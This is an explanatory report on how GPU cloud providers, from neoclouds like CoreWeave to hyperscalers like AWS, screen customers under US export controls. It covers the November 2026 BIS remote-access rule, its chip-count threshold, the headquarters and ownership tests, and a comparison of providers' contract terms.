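# Customer screening at neoclouds compared with hyperscalers

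## What neoclouds and hyperscalers sell, and what customer screening consists of

A neocloud is a cloud company that mainly rents out graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that developers use to train and run most AI models. CoreWeave, Lambda, Crusoe and Nebius are among the best known. Their larger rivals, the hyperscalers, are the general-purpose clouds Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, which rent out GPUs alongside storage, databases and many other services. Both offer remote access, meaning that customers use the chips over a network without possessing them.

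Remote access matters to governments because it can undo an export control. The United States restricts shipments of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company that cannot import a chip may still be able to rent one in a third country. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, issued a rule on such rentals, which it says is meant to stop customers from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). Preventing this depends largely on customer screening, the checks a provider makes before and during service on who a customer is, who owns it and what it will do. A provider's formal duty or program to verify identity and ownership is usually called know-your-customer (KYC), a term from banking.

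Neoclouds have a reputation for screening customers less strictly than hyperscalers do. Any difference would come partly from what each sells, since a provider has much less opportunity to check a customer who rents by the hour with a card than one who signs a five-year contract.

### Types of provider

Analysts disagree about which companies count as neoclouds. TechInsights' *Neoclouds Currently Growing by Over 200% per Year* describes them as fairly new start-ups, or crypto miners moving into high-performance computing, that concentrate on GPUs, whereas Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell a broad portfolio. Attwood (2025), in *Neocloud GPU-as-a-service (GPUaaS) providers*, uses a narrower definition that includes only providers that rent out GPUs without selling "traditional" cloud computing. Read strictly, this definition does not fit even CoreWeave well, because CoreWeave's *2025 Annual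 Report* lists ordinary processors, file and object storage, networking and developer tools among its products. Defining neoclouds by their main business works better, because CoreWeave sells nearly all of these products to customers who came for the GPUs.

The same test excludes some firms that others count as neoclouds. Synergy Research Group's *Neocloud Market Forecast to Approach $400B by 2031* (2026) names Core Scientific among the leading neoclouds, but Core Scientific is a bitcoin miner that leases data center space to CoreWeave, so it is closer to a landlord than to a neocloud.

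A regional provider is a smaller GPU cloud that operates mainly in one country or region, often outside the United States. According to ABI Research, small specialist clouds are appealing partly because they support regional compliance, for instance with rules that keep data inside a country. There are many regional providers, and most are in the same business as neoclouds. Becher (2025), in *AI’s Insatiable Compute Demand Has Sparked a Neocloud Gold Rush*, counted more than 100 neoclouds worldwide, of which only about ten were gaining serious traction in the United States. Nanos, Nishball and Shen (2025), in the research firm SemiAnalysis's *ClusterMAX™ 2.0*, track 209 providers, but that total includes hyperscalers, marketplaces and government-backed projects.

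Oracle is the hardest firm to classify, but it is best described as a large general-purpose cloud outside the three hyperscalers. It isn't a neocloud, because it sells a general-purpose cloud and has a large software business. Yet GPU buyers compare it with neoclouds, and Nanos and colleagues put it in the same quality tier as Nebius, Crusoe and Azure. In the third quarter of 2026, Oracle held about 4 percent of the world market for cloud infrastructure, compared with Google's 16 percent (Haranas, 2026, *Cloud Market Share Q3*, citing Synergy's data). Akamai, with about 1 percent, is neither a neocloud nor a hyperscaler. It became known for delivering web content from servers close to users and later added cloud computing, including GPUs.

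The classification of a telecom company that rents out GPUs depends on whether one considers the whole company or only its GPU arm. The company as a whole earns most of its revenue from phone and internet subscriptions, but a GPU arm that serves mostly domestic customers is effectively a regional provider. For screening, the arm is the relevant unit because customers apply to it for access to chips.

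Neoclouds still account for a small share of overall cloud revenue. Haranas gives CoreWeave 2 percent of a $168 billion quarter, compared with 61 percent for AWS, Microsoft and Google combined. But that market includes storage, databases and other services that have no bearing on access to AI chips, so Nvidia's sales are a better guide. *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that Nvidia's data center sales in its latest quarter included $60.1 billion to hyperscalers, a group that here includes Meta, and $47.5 billion to "AI Clouds, Industrial & Enterprise". The second category also covers other businesses, so $47.5 billion is an upper limit on sales to neoclouds, but even a good part of it would be a large share of the world's new AI chips. Neoclouds are also growing fast. Synergy Research Group put their revenue at more than $25 billion for 2025,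 and *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026) reports that CoreWeave alone took in $3.66 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 168 percent on the year.

### How customers rent GPUs

The simplest form of rental is self-service by the hour. A customer opens an account on a website, enters a card number, picks a machine and has it running within minutes. Billing stops when the customer shuts the machine down, and nobody at the provider needs to speak to the customer.

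Reserved clusters are a bigger commitment. The customer takes a block of a few dozen to several thousand GPUs, connected by a fast internal network so that they can work on one job. Nanos and colleagues' checklist for rating providers includes terms of one, three and six months and one, two and three years. Orders of any size usually go through a salesperson and end in a signed contract.

The largest customers take whole data halls or buildings for several years under take-or-pay contracts, which require them to pay for the agreed capacity whether or not they use it. They sometimes sign before the building exists. Becher cites a $50 billion partnership in which the neocloud Fluidstack is to build data centers in Texas and New York to suit the needs of the AI developer Anthropic.

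Committed contracts, typically lasting two to five years, brought in 96 percent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, according to CRN's *Seven Things To Know About CoreWeave’s S-1*, a summary of its stock-market prospectus. By the end of 2025 the average committed contract ran for about five years. CoreWeave relies on these contracts because it pays for most of its equipment with debt, and customers' promises to pay regardless of use support the loans. It also offers pay-as-you-go access, but when its shareholder letter reports growth in customer numbers, it counts only customers that have committed at least $1 million. Buyers without a commitment may find little to rent, since the chief executive described near-term capacity as "effectively sold out" in August 2026, according to *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity* (Gerut, 2026).

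CoreWeave is not representative of all neoclouds. Lambda, Nebius and many smaller providers let individuals sign up online. Some marketplaces take card payments for machines they do not own, which leaves it unclear who is supposed to check the customer. The hyperscalers grew through self-service. By number of customers, if not by revenue, they are still mainly a business of online accounts and metered use, though they also sell reserved capacity and multi-year deals to large buyers.

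Neoclouds and hyperscalers also sell to each other. CoreWeave says several hyperscalers are both its customers and its competitors, and Becher puts Microsoft's reported spending on neoclouds above $60 billion. If Microsoft rents a neocloud's GPUs and offers them to Azure users, the neocloud has only Microsoft to screen, and screening the Azure users falls to Microsoft.

### The five steps of screening

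Screening begins with the customer's identity. A person may have to provide only an email address, a phone number and a payment card, though stricter providers also ask for a passport scan and a live photograph. A company provides its registration number, its address and the name of someone authorized to sign. This evidence can show that the person or company exists, but not whom the applicant is acting for. A card is weak evidence even of identity, because the provider learns only that a bank approved the charge, and a bank will approve charges on a stolen card until the owner reports it.

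The provider then compares the name with government lists of sanctioned and denied parties. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the US Treasury, runs economic sanctions and publishes the names of the people and organizations they cover. The Entity List, which BIS maintains, names organizations that may not receive controlled US goods without a license. Software can run the comparison in seconds, but it has to allow for variant spellings, especially of names transliterated from Chinese, Arabic or Russian. The looser the matching, the more false alarms staff have to clear by hand. A clean result shows only that the name the customer supplied is not on the lists. That name may be new, or may belong to a company that exists only to make the purchase.

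To check ownership, a provider traces a customer's shareholders up to the ultimate parent. It can use company registers, annual reports, commercial databases and documents from the customer. These checks have mattered more legally since the BIS rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the rule depends on where a customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. A provider cannot always trace ownership fully, because some offshore registers do not publish shareholders and nominees can hold shares for hidden owners. Even a complete and accurate ownership chart does not show who will use the chips.

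In the fourth step, intended use, the provider asks what the chips are for and writes the answer into the contract. With a large order, the provider's engineers can judge whether the answer makes sense, because the number of GPUs, the network and the storage should suit the job. But they cannot tell whether it is true, because a cluster that trains a shopping recommender can also train a model for a military customer. The written statement still gives the provider grounds to cut the customer off if it later proves false.

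Monitoring after signup is the only step that deals with what a customer does rather than what it declares. The provider can see where logins come from, who pays the bills, how many GPUs are running and for how long. CoreWeave describes software that tracks GPUs, networks and storage in real time and keeps an audit history. The software is meant to catch failing machines, but a provider could also use such records to see that a customer had kept thousands of chips busy on one job for weeks, though not what the job was. Many AI customers rent "bare metal", meaning whole machines without the provider software that normally divides a server among several users, so the provider can see less of what happens inside them. Users can also easily disguise their location by logging in through a computer in another country.

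### Two invented customers

A student in Manchester who rents one GPU for 40 hours for a weekend project would pay $100 at an assumed price of $2.50 an hour. A company in Singapore that rents 2,000 GPUs for three years would be buying about 52.6 million GPU-hours, for about $131 million at the same price. Any provider could have a lawyer spend weeks reviewing the company's order, but none could afford an hour of a lawyer's time on the student's.

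The provider identifies the student by an email address, a phone code and a working payment card. Its software checks the name against sanctions lists. A common name may match a sanctioned person's, in which case the provider has to ask for a date of birth. There is no ownership to trace. To cover intended use, the student ticks a box accepting the terms of service. The provider relies mostly on monitoring, chiefly a cap on how many GPUs a new account can start and an alert if the account suddenly behaves like a stolen one.

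A determined buyer could pass these checks, but that would hardly matter if the buyer got only one GPU. A buyer who opened 2,000 such accounts would have 2,000 separate machines without the fast network needed to train a large model. Separate machines can still run a trained model, so a provider has reason to look for accounts that share a payment card, device or login pattern.

The Singapore company passes the identity check because its registration number, local director, office and bank account are all real. It also passes the list check because neither its name nor its director's is on the OFAC lists or the Entity List. A provider that ran only these two checks would sign the company as a customer.

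The Singapore register shows a single shareholder, a holding company in the British Virgin Islands, where the public cannot look up shareholders. The provider therefore has to ask the customer who owns the holding company, and the documents name a software group headquartered in Hangzhou, China. The BIS rule covers the group because of where it is headquartered, which no list check would have revealed. The lists contain the names of particular organizations, and the subsidiary has its own name. The Hangzhou group may not be on any list either, so the provider could search every database for the parent's name and find no match.

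The ownership check fails too if the Singapore company belongs to Singaporeans who plan to pass the capacity on to the Hangzhou group, because the ownership chart shows no link to the group. But the arrangement may still need a license, since the rule, in Morrison Foerster's account, covers significant computing power that a data center provides "to or for" such companies. The provider's best option is to ask who will log in and from where, forbid resale in the contract, and monitor usage. If engineers in Hangzhou connect directly, monitoring would reveal the arrangement within days. If they connect through a server in Singapore, the only evidence may be the payments, or the fact that a customer with a dozen employees keeps 2,000 GPUs busy around the clock.

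The facts can also change over three years. If the Hangzhou group buys the Singapore company in the fourteenth month, every answer the customer gave at signing would have been true when given. The provider will learn of the sale only if the contract requires the customer to report it or if the provider's staff check the register again.

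## Which customers US rules restrict

US rules can restrict a cloud customer if it is on a government list, it is located in a restricted country, it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in one, or it plans a prohibited use. Any one of these can be enough, which matters most for Chinese-owned companies outside China. For years, these companies could rent advanced chips that no one could ship to them without a license. Since November 19, 2026, large rentals to them have generally needed a license too, at least when the data center is outside the United States.

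### The four tests

The restrictions on a listed customer depend on the list. OFAC's main list bars Americans and US companies from almost all dealings, including services, with the people and organizations on it, so renting one of them a single GPU for an hour is a violation. The ban extends to any company in which listed parties together own 50 percent or more, even if OFAC has not named it. BIS's Entity List restricts the supply of goods, software and technology, and BIS has not traditionally treated computing time as any of these. BIS adopted an ownership rule like OFAC's in September 2025 and suspended it that November for a year, so a careful provider checks customers' owners against both lists.

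US rules treat a customer's location differently for goods and services. Anyone who ships an advanced AI chip to China needs a license, whoever receives it. US sanctions on Cuba, Iran and North Korea also cover most services, so a US cloud generally cannot serve a business in Tehran. No comparable ban covers services to China, and a login from Shanghai does not by itself bar a US cloud from serving a customer.

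The headquarters test applies to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo. These include China, and US export rules count Hong Kong as part of China. BIS began applying the test to shipments of advanced chips in October 2023 to stop Chinese companies from taking delivery through subsidiaries elsewhere, and it issued guidance on headquarters in mid-2026. The founders' nationality does not matter, so a startup that moves from Beijing to Singapore may pass. But a provider has to judge whether managers actually run the company from Singapore or have only registered an address there.

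A customer that passes the other three tests can still fail the use test. The export regulations require a license to supply items for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and for certain missiles, and restrict supplies to the military intelligence services of China and several other countries. In May 2025 BIS warned chip suppliers that these restrictions could apply when a cloud provider trains AI models for customers with such purposes.

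The invented Singapore company from the previous section, which wants 2,000 GPUs for three years, shows how the results can differ. Suppose the data center is in Japan and the company plans to train a customer-service chatbot.

| Test | The facts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| List | Neither the company nor its parent is on a list | Pass |
| Location | The office and staff are in Singapore and the chips in Japan | Pass |
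| Headquarters | The ultimate parent is in Hangzhou, China | Fail |
| Use | A commercial chatbot | Pass |

A German carmaker's design office in Shanghai would fail the location test, so nobody could ship the GPUs there without a license. The office would pass the headquarters test, though, so it could rent the same GPUs in Japan without triggering the new rule.

The November rule applies based on where a data center's customers have their headquarters, even if the data center itself is in Japan or Norway. Even specialist reporters confuse location with headquarters. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, described the rule as restricting data centers in countries under arms embargoes. A provider that relied on this description would check its own building's address and skip the ownership search that the rule depends on.

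### Why renting did not count as exporting

Export law developed to control things that cross borders. A company exports when it ships a server to Shanghai or lets someone there download controlled software, but a customer in Shanghai who runs a program on a server in Virginia receives only the output. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS issued an advisory opinion in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was outside the export regulations, and reaffirmed this in 2014. BIS took a similar view of software that foreign users could run remotely, as long as they could not download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

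This position did little harm while the machines were ordinary servers. It became a serious gap after October 2022, when the United States began restricting advanced AI chips, because much of a chip's value to an AI developer is in its output. Under the 2023 headquarters test, a Chinese-owned operator needed a license to receive advanced chips in Malaysia, but a Malaysian-owned operator could receive them and rent them to the same Chinese company.

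The government's first broad attempt to deal with cloud customers was a KYC rule that BIS proposed in January 2024. US cloud providers would have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers, make sure their foreign resellers did the same, and report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The rule would have covered customers from every foreign country and applied to machines inside the United States, but it would not have barred Chinese companies from renting. BIS had not finalized it by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind its AI reporting duties, and a proposed rule is not binding. The summary of the November 2026 rule does not mention the proposal.

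In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the much broader AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, with different terms for different groups of countries. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally rescind it until November 2026. Morrison Foerster points out that this left companies unsure for eighteen months which parts of the rule still applied, since some parts had only codified earlier BIS guidance.

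In a further rule in January 2026, BIS agreed to consider applications to ship some chips to China case by case, up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200. One condition of a license was that the buyer screen its own customers, so a cloud that needed no license for its chips had no such duty.

The November rule followed on the 19th. BIS used a procedure that let it skip the usual advance notice and comment, but it is taking comments until January 19, 2027, so the details may still change. Unusually for an export rule, BIS credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it. Because of an executive order, the rule uses the term "super intelligence" wherever earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", but the "advanced SI semiconductors" it covers are the familiar AI chips.

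How much the rule departs from earlier controls is disputed. In the rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". Wiley's lawyers conclude that before the rule, US export controls did not stop data centers from offering remote access to customers in places where shipping the chips would have needed a license. Morrison Foerster describes some of BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments as "contestable". If some of those deployments already needed a license, a provider that served Chinese companies in 2025 could face penalties. On Wiley's account, however, the provider was using a gap in the controls that BIS had confirmed twice.

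### Who needs a license under section 744.24

Section 744.24 of the export regulations is the part of the November rule that deals with rentals. It restricts the supply of chips to a data center when the supplier knows that the data center will provide a significant volume of computing power to or for companies that fail the headquarters test. The customer never needs a license; that duty falls on whoever sends the chips or, in some cases, on the data center. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news site's summary of that research firm's work, describes the rule as treating remote access as an export, although the legal mechanism is less direct.

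A server maker that sells to a cloud provider in Norway has to consider the provider's customers as well as the provider. If it knows that a Hangzhou company will rent a large part of the cluster, it needs a license before it ships. BIS will review applications case by case, so applicants will be less certain of the outcome than they would be under a stated presumption of approval or denial.

The duty passes to the data center when its customers change after delivery. Suppose the Norwegian cloud buys its chips to serve European customers and signs the Hangzhou company as a customer a year later. US export law treats a change in how someone uses a controlled item within a foreign country as a transfer, even if the item stays in the same rack. The cloud's owner or operator would need a license for it. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if whoever holds the chips had no part in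 the original purchase, so a company that buys a used cluster takes on the same duty.

The control covers advanced AI chips, the computers that contain them, and related software and technology. It excludes high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor, when it is shipped separately. US export rules normally exempt foreign-made products with only a small share of controlled US content, but that exemption does not apply under section 744.24. A provider cannot avoid the rule by buying servers from a manufacturer in Taiwan or Europe if the chips inside are controlled.

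The rules also cover indirect access, which affects neoclouds that rent GPUs to hyperscalers. Microsoft, as a neocloud's customer, passes all four tests. But if a Chinese-headquartered company used enough of the neocloud's GPUs through Azure, the neocloud's data center would be indirectly providing the computing power. The neocloud's contract can require Microsoft to keep such customers off the GPUs or to notify the neocloud when they start using them.

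### What counts as knowledge

A supplier needs a license only if it has "knowledge" of the prohibited use at the time of the transaction. The export regulations have long defined knowledge to include awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen, so a supplier can have it without being told of the use. The regulations allow officials to infer this awareness when a person consciously disregards known facts or deliberately avoids learning them.

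This means that a provider cannot trace the Singapore company's ownership only as far as the holding company in the British Virgin Islands and then claim not to know who owns it. An owner hidden offshore, a 2,000-GPU order and a customer with a dozen employees together give the provider reason to ask. If it asks, receives convincing documents and checks them, it is in a much stronger position, even if the documents later turn out to be forged.

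The Bureau of Industry and Security also expects data centers and chip exporters to conduct "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in Macau or a D:5 country. These checks are broader than the license requirement. If a Chinese investor holds 30 percent of a company headquartered in Singapore, the company would not normally have a Chinese ultimate parent, and renting to it would not need a license on that ground. The provider still has to identify the investor and consider whether the investor controls the company by other means, such as the right to appoint most of the board.

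The rule draws no line between neoclouds, hyperscalers and regional providers. A 20-person GPU cloud has to interpret the same ownership chart as Amazon.

### The threshold in chips

Computing power is "significant" under the rule when its aggregate total processing performance (TPP) exceeds 12,000,000. TPP is how many trillions of operations a chip can perform per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Multiplying by bit length puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale, because a chip can usually do twice as many operations when the numbers are half as long.

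The US measure excludes sparsity, a shortcut in which a chip skips a regular pattern of zeros in the data. Nvidia's advertised figure for the H100, about 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, assumes sparsity, so the comparable figure is half that, 1,979 trillion. Multiplying by 8 bits gives a TPP of 15,832. The B200 performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second without sparsity, for a TPP of 36,000. Dividing 12,000,000 by a chip's TPP gives the number of chips at which a cluster crosses the threshold.

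| Nvidia chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to cross | Eight-chip servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 4,992 | 2,404 | 301 |
| H100 (2022) | 15,832 | 758 | 95 |
| B200 (2024) | 36,000 | 334 | 42 |

The Singapore company's 2,000 GPUs would total about 31.7 million TPP if they were H100s, more than two and a half times the threshold. If they were A100s, they would total just under 10 million, and section 744.24 would not apply. As chips improve, a restricted company will be able to rent fewer of them without a license unless BIS raises the threshold.

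The threshold would slow a company trying to reach the frontier, but a cluster just below it can still train a respectable model and run finished ones. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that the final training of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million hours on Nvidia H800s, which have the same TPP as the H100. At that rate, 757 H100s could do the same work in about five months, and would cost roughly $7 million at the $2.50 an hour assumed in the previous section. Those figures exclude the experiments before the final training, and leading models now take far more computing power than V3 did.

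Morrison Foerster and Wiley give slightly different descriptions of how computing power is counted toward the threshold. Wiley's summary refers to computing power that a data center provides to "an entity" with the relevant headquarters, which could mean that each customer has its own allowance. Morrison Foerster refers to "companies" and advises operators to consider separating the machines that serve these customers from the rest, which suggests one total for all of them. Ten Chinese-headquartered customers with 100 H100s each would be far below the threshold if counted separately, but above it if counted together. Until BIS clarifies the point, a cautious provider will use the combined total.

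The total also includes chips across "linked data centers", which are sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A provider that runs 400 H100s in Oslo and 400 in Tokyo for Chinese-headquartered customers has about 6.3 million TPP at each site. If the sites are linked, the total is 12.7 million and the provider needs a license.

This way of counting is likely to affect hyperscalers more than small clouds. Hyperscalers connect their sites so that customers can move work between them, and their many customers include ordinary Chinese-headquartered businesses that rent a few GPUs each. These rentals could add up to a regulated amount without any one of them attracting notice. A regional provider that owns only 500 H100s cannot reach the threshold, so it has no reason under section 744.24 to investigate any customer's ultimate parent. OFAC's lists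 still apply wherever US sanctions law does.

A Chinese company could therefore get around the rule by renting 700 H100s from each of three unconnected providers, since each rental would be below the threshold. None of the providers would necessarily know about the other two. The company could not easily combine the three clusters to train one large model, but it could train a smaller model on each.

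### Existing services and recommender systems

Data centers that already provided significant computing power to these companies before the rule came out have 90 days to get a license if they want to continue. AIAIAI.FYI reports that the period ends on February 17, 2027. A data center that continues without a license will "face future export restrictions", which suggests that the main penalty would be difficulty getting more chips. That could be worse than a fine for a growing neocloud, which has to keep buying new chips to stay competitive.

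A shorter grace period lets chips that were already in transit on November 19 complete their journey until December 21, 2026, if they meet certain conditions. Some customers and providers have acted before either deadline. By December 5, SemiAnalysis was tracking $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that had been delayed or canceled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI.

The license requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", the software that online retailers and social media companies use to choose which products, posts or videos to show each person. BIS exempted these systems because, in its view, they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption is commercially important because large Chinese internet companies need large numbers of GPUs for recommendations.

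The exemption also makes the rule depend on what the customer intends to do with the chips, and not only on where it is headquartered. A Chinese shopping company could rent 5,000 H100s to rank products without a license, but would need one to train a chatbot on the same machines. A provider that cannot see inside the machines has to rely on the customer's description and on indirect signs, which makes the exemption the easiest part of the rule for a dishonest customer to abuse. A recommender that serves live shoppers should have traffic that rises and falls with the time of day, whereas a large training run keeps the chips busy at a steady rate for weeks. But companies also train recommenders in long runs, so a steady load would be a reason to ask questions and not proof of a false declaration.

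### Data centers inside the United States

The rule's wording leaves some doubt about whether it covers data centers in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's summary refers to "overseas data centers", and the stated aim concerns computing power in foreign data centers. But the description of section 744.24 refers to data centers "wherever located".

The structure of export law suggests that the control does not cover chips already in a US data center. Section 744.24 applies to exports, reexports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and transfers within a foreign country. A chip that stays in Ohio undergoes none of these, even if its user is in Hangzhou. On this reading, a neocloud in Ohio can rent 5,000 H100s to a Hangzhou company without a license under the section, if the company passes the list and use tests.

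New chips are harder to classify. Most of Nvidia's chips come from factories in Taiwan, and many of the servers come from assembly plants in Mexico. Shipping a chip from Taiwan to Mexico on its way to Ohio is a reexport, and if the supplier knows that the Ohio data center will serve the Hangzhou company, "wherever located" could be read to require a license for that shipment. It would be odd for the need for a license to depend on where the server was assembled, and the repeated references to foreign data centers make it more likely that BIS did not intend this. A US provider with large Chinese-headquartered customers would still be wise to ask BIS before placing its next order.

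If the narrower reading is right, whether the same rental requires a license can depend on where the data center is. A provider with sites in both Ohio and Norway would need a license to serve the Hangzhou company from Norway but not from Ohio. The 2024 KYC proposal would have covered the Ohio rental, but only by requiring the provider to verify and record the customer's identity.

### Bills in Congress

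The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS require a license for a foreign customer to use a controlled chip over a network, even when no chip is shipped or transferred. BIS's authority under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers exports, reexports and transfers within a country, and the bill would add remote access to that list. The House passed an earlier version in September 2024, but it lapsed at the end of that Congress. The House passed the present bill by a large majority in January 2026, sending it to the Senate.

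The bill would mainly give BIS firmer legal ground for restricting rentals and let it cover data centers inside the United States. BIS would still have to write the rules, since the bill itself would not prohibit any rental. The annual defense bill, which Congress often uses to pass measures that might stall on their own, also contains chip provisions. In the meantime, the November rule rests on the 2018 act, and a provider could argue in court that BIS has stretched a law about moving goods to cover a service that does not involve moving any.

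## What each provider says it checks

Under the November rule, whether a large rental needs a license can depend on where the customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. AWS, CoreWeave, Crusoe and Nebius do not ask for this location in their standard terms, but Exoscale, a small European cloud, has a form, *End User Certificate GPU* (2025), on which customers certify where their headquarters and parent companies are.

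Published terms are imperfect evidence of what a provider does, because their main purpose is to settle who is responsible when something goes wrong. A provider may also run checks it does not describe, partly because a description would help people evade them. All the dated documents compared below are older than the November rule, and some providers may have changed their forms since.

### Countries, owners and resale

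Providers exclude different countries, though neither CoreWeave nor Nebius excludes China. Customers who accept CoreWeave's *Terms of Service* (2022) promise that they are not in Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria or Crimea. This list is out of date. It omits the Donetsk and Luhansk regions of Ukraine, which the US embargoed four months before CoreWeave last changed the terms, and it still includes Syria, although the US ended its main Syria sanctions program in 2025. Nebius (2026) excludes countries under comprehensive sanctions, as well as Russia and Belarus.

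E2E Networks, an Indian regional provider, refuses customers from certain countries. Its *Sanctioned Country Policy for US Export Law* (2025) lists 46 countries and regions, and E2E explains on an undated help page, *Restricted D5 Countries*, that nobody in them can register. The help page's title is misleading, because the list is about twice as long as Country Group D:5 and includes Saudi Arabia and Vietnam. The block covers all of E2E's services, so a company in Riyadh cannot rent even an ordinary server.

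Google sets more specific limits on hardware it ships than on computing it rents. Google Cloud's *GDC air-gapped Appliance Restricted Destination List* (2025) covers a server that Google delivers to the customer's own site, and it bars shipment to China or Hong Kong without Google's written approval. For rentals, Google's terms contain a general ban on uses that violate export controls. Google extended the ban to AI agents in October 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Terms*, a page that tracks changes to the terms.

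Several providers ask about owners, but mostly to check whether they are on a list. AWS (2026) requires a promise that covers the customer, anyone who owns or controls it, and its banks. Nebius requires a similar promise and separately asks whether any ultimate owner is in Russia or Belarus. Nebius grew out of the international businesses of Yandex, the Russian internet company, which probably explains its concern with those two countries. The clause shows that a provider can easily ask about ownership and location in a standard contract, and Nebius could extend the question to China by adding one word.

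CoreWeave's standard terms do not mention a customer's owners. In its undated free-trial terms, customers promise that their affiliates, defined to include companies that control them, are not on any restricted list. Only the trial terms name the Entity List. On paper, CoreWeave therefore asks more of trial users than of paying customers. The most likely reason is that the standard terms are old. CoreWeave last modified them in June 2022, a few months before the United States began restricting advanced AI chips. Google Cloud logged changes to its terms on 13 dates in the first seven months of 2026.

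Crusoe (2026) does not ask about owners in its terms, but it requires customers to report a change of control within 30 days. If the Hangzhou group bought the hypothetical Singapore company in the fourteenth month of its contract, the company would breach Crusoe's terms by not reporting the sale, but it would not clearly breach CoreWeave's standard terms.

Most of the providers restrict resale, which would let a customer pass GPUs to someone the provider has never screened. A version of Google's terms for US government buyers, distributed by the reseller Carahsoft, forbids customers to "sell, resell, sublicense, transfer, or distribute" the services. Crusoe's ban uses the same five verbs. CoreWeave forbids customers to rent out or transfer access except through its own reseller program, and Nebius and Exoscale require written consent for transfers.

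These bans leave a large gap because customers may still build products for other people. Crusoe allows any application that has "material value independent of the Services". A startup that rents GPUs to run a paid chatbot is therefore an ordinary customer, even if most of its paying users are in Shanghai. AWS makes its customers responsible for what their end users do, so any screening of those users is the customer's job.

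In the table, "not stated" means the answer is not in the listed documents. "Not checked" means the comparison did not cover those terms, which include all of Azure's and Lambda's.

| Provider and documents | Countries excluded | Owners | Promise or verification | Resale | Extra review of large orders | Inspection and suspension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS: agreement, June 1, 2026; service terms, May 11, 2026 | None named | Must not be on lists | Promise; AWS can request information about content | No | Not stated; requests for higher limits must be accurate | Content only to run the service or obey the law; can suspend at once on notice |
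| Azure | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Google Cloud: terms changed October 2026 | Not checked for rentals | Not checked | General ban on export violations; verification not checked | No, in the version for US government buyers | Not checked | Not checked |
| CoreWeave: terms, June 30, 2022; use policy, September 17, 2021 | Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria, Crimea | Not stated | Promise | Only through its reseller program | Not stated | Can read any information needed to enforce the terms; can suspend |
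| CoreWeave free trials: undated | None named | Controlling companies must not be on lists | Promise; documents on request | No | Not stated; CoreWeave can refuse any application | Can monitor use; can end the trial at any time |
| Lambda | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Crusoe: terms, July 29, 2026 | None named | Not stated at signup; must report a change of control | Promise; collects unspecified compliance information | No | Not stated | Can review customer data in an investigation; can suspend at once to obey the law |
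| Nebius: agreement, March 11, 2026 | Russia, Belarus and countries under comprehensive sanctions | Must not be on lists or in Russia or Belarus | Promise; documents on request | Transfer of rights only with consent | Not stated; sets quotas for each customer | Scans public resources; can suspend on reasonable doubt |
| Exoscale: certificate, December 1, 2025 | Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, including China | Parents and owners of 50 percent or more must be elsewhere | Promise; can audit | Only with consent | Not stated | Can audit; can suspend at once |
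| E2E Networks: policy, September 16, 2025; country list, undated | 46 countries and regions, including China | Not stated | Due diligence on every signup; method not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Blocks registration from listed countries; otherwise not stated |

### Warranty and verification

Most entries in the third and fourth columns of the table are warranties, in which the customer promises that it is not restricted, rather than verification, in which the provider checks whether that is true. This is the case for hyperscalers, neoclouds and regional providers.

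AWS customers "represent and warrant" that they and "any party that owns or controls" them are not under sanctions or on a restricted list. Nebius customers promise that they are "not owned or controlled by" anyone on a sanctions list. Exoscale customers certify that "the company's headquarters and its parent entities are not located" in the excluded countries. Exoscale stores the name and email address of the person who clicked to accept, the time, and the form version. This record can prove that someone made the certification, but not that it is true.

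The wording still matters because an honest customer will refuse to sign a false statement. The Singapore company could truthfully accept the list warranties of AWS, CoreWeave and Nebius, since neither it nor its parent in Hangzhou is on a list, but not Exoscale's certificate. E2E's country list would not stop the company, because it is in Singapore, but E2E's further checks might.

A customer's general promise to obey the law may not cover a rental that breaks export rules. The November rule requires the chip supplier or the data center to get the license, so the Singapore company could rent 2,000 H100s without one and arguably break no export law itself. Crusoe forbids any use that "causes the breach of" export or sanctions law, which would include a breach by Crusoe. AWS would have to rely on a clause that lets it suspend a customer whose use could expose AWS to liability.

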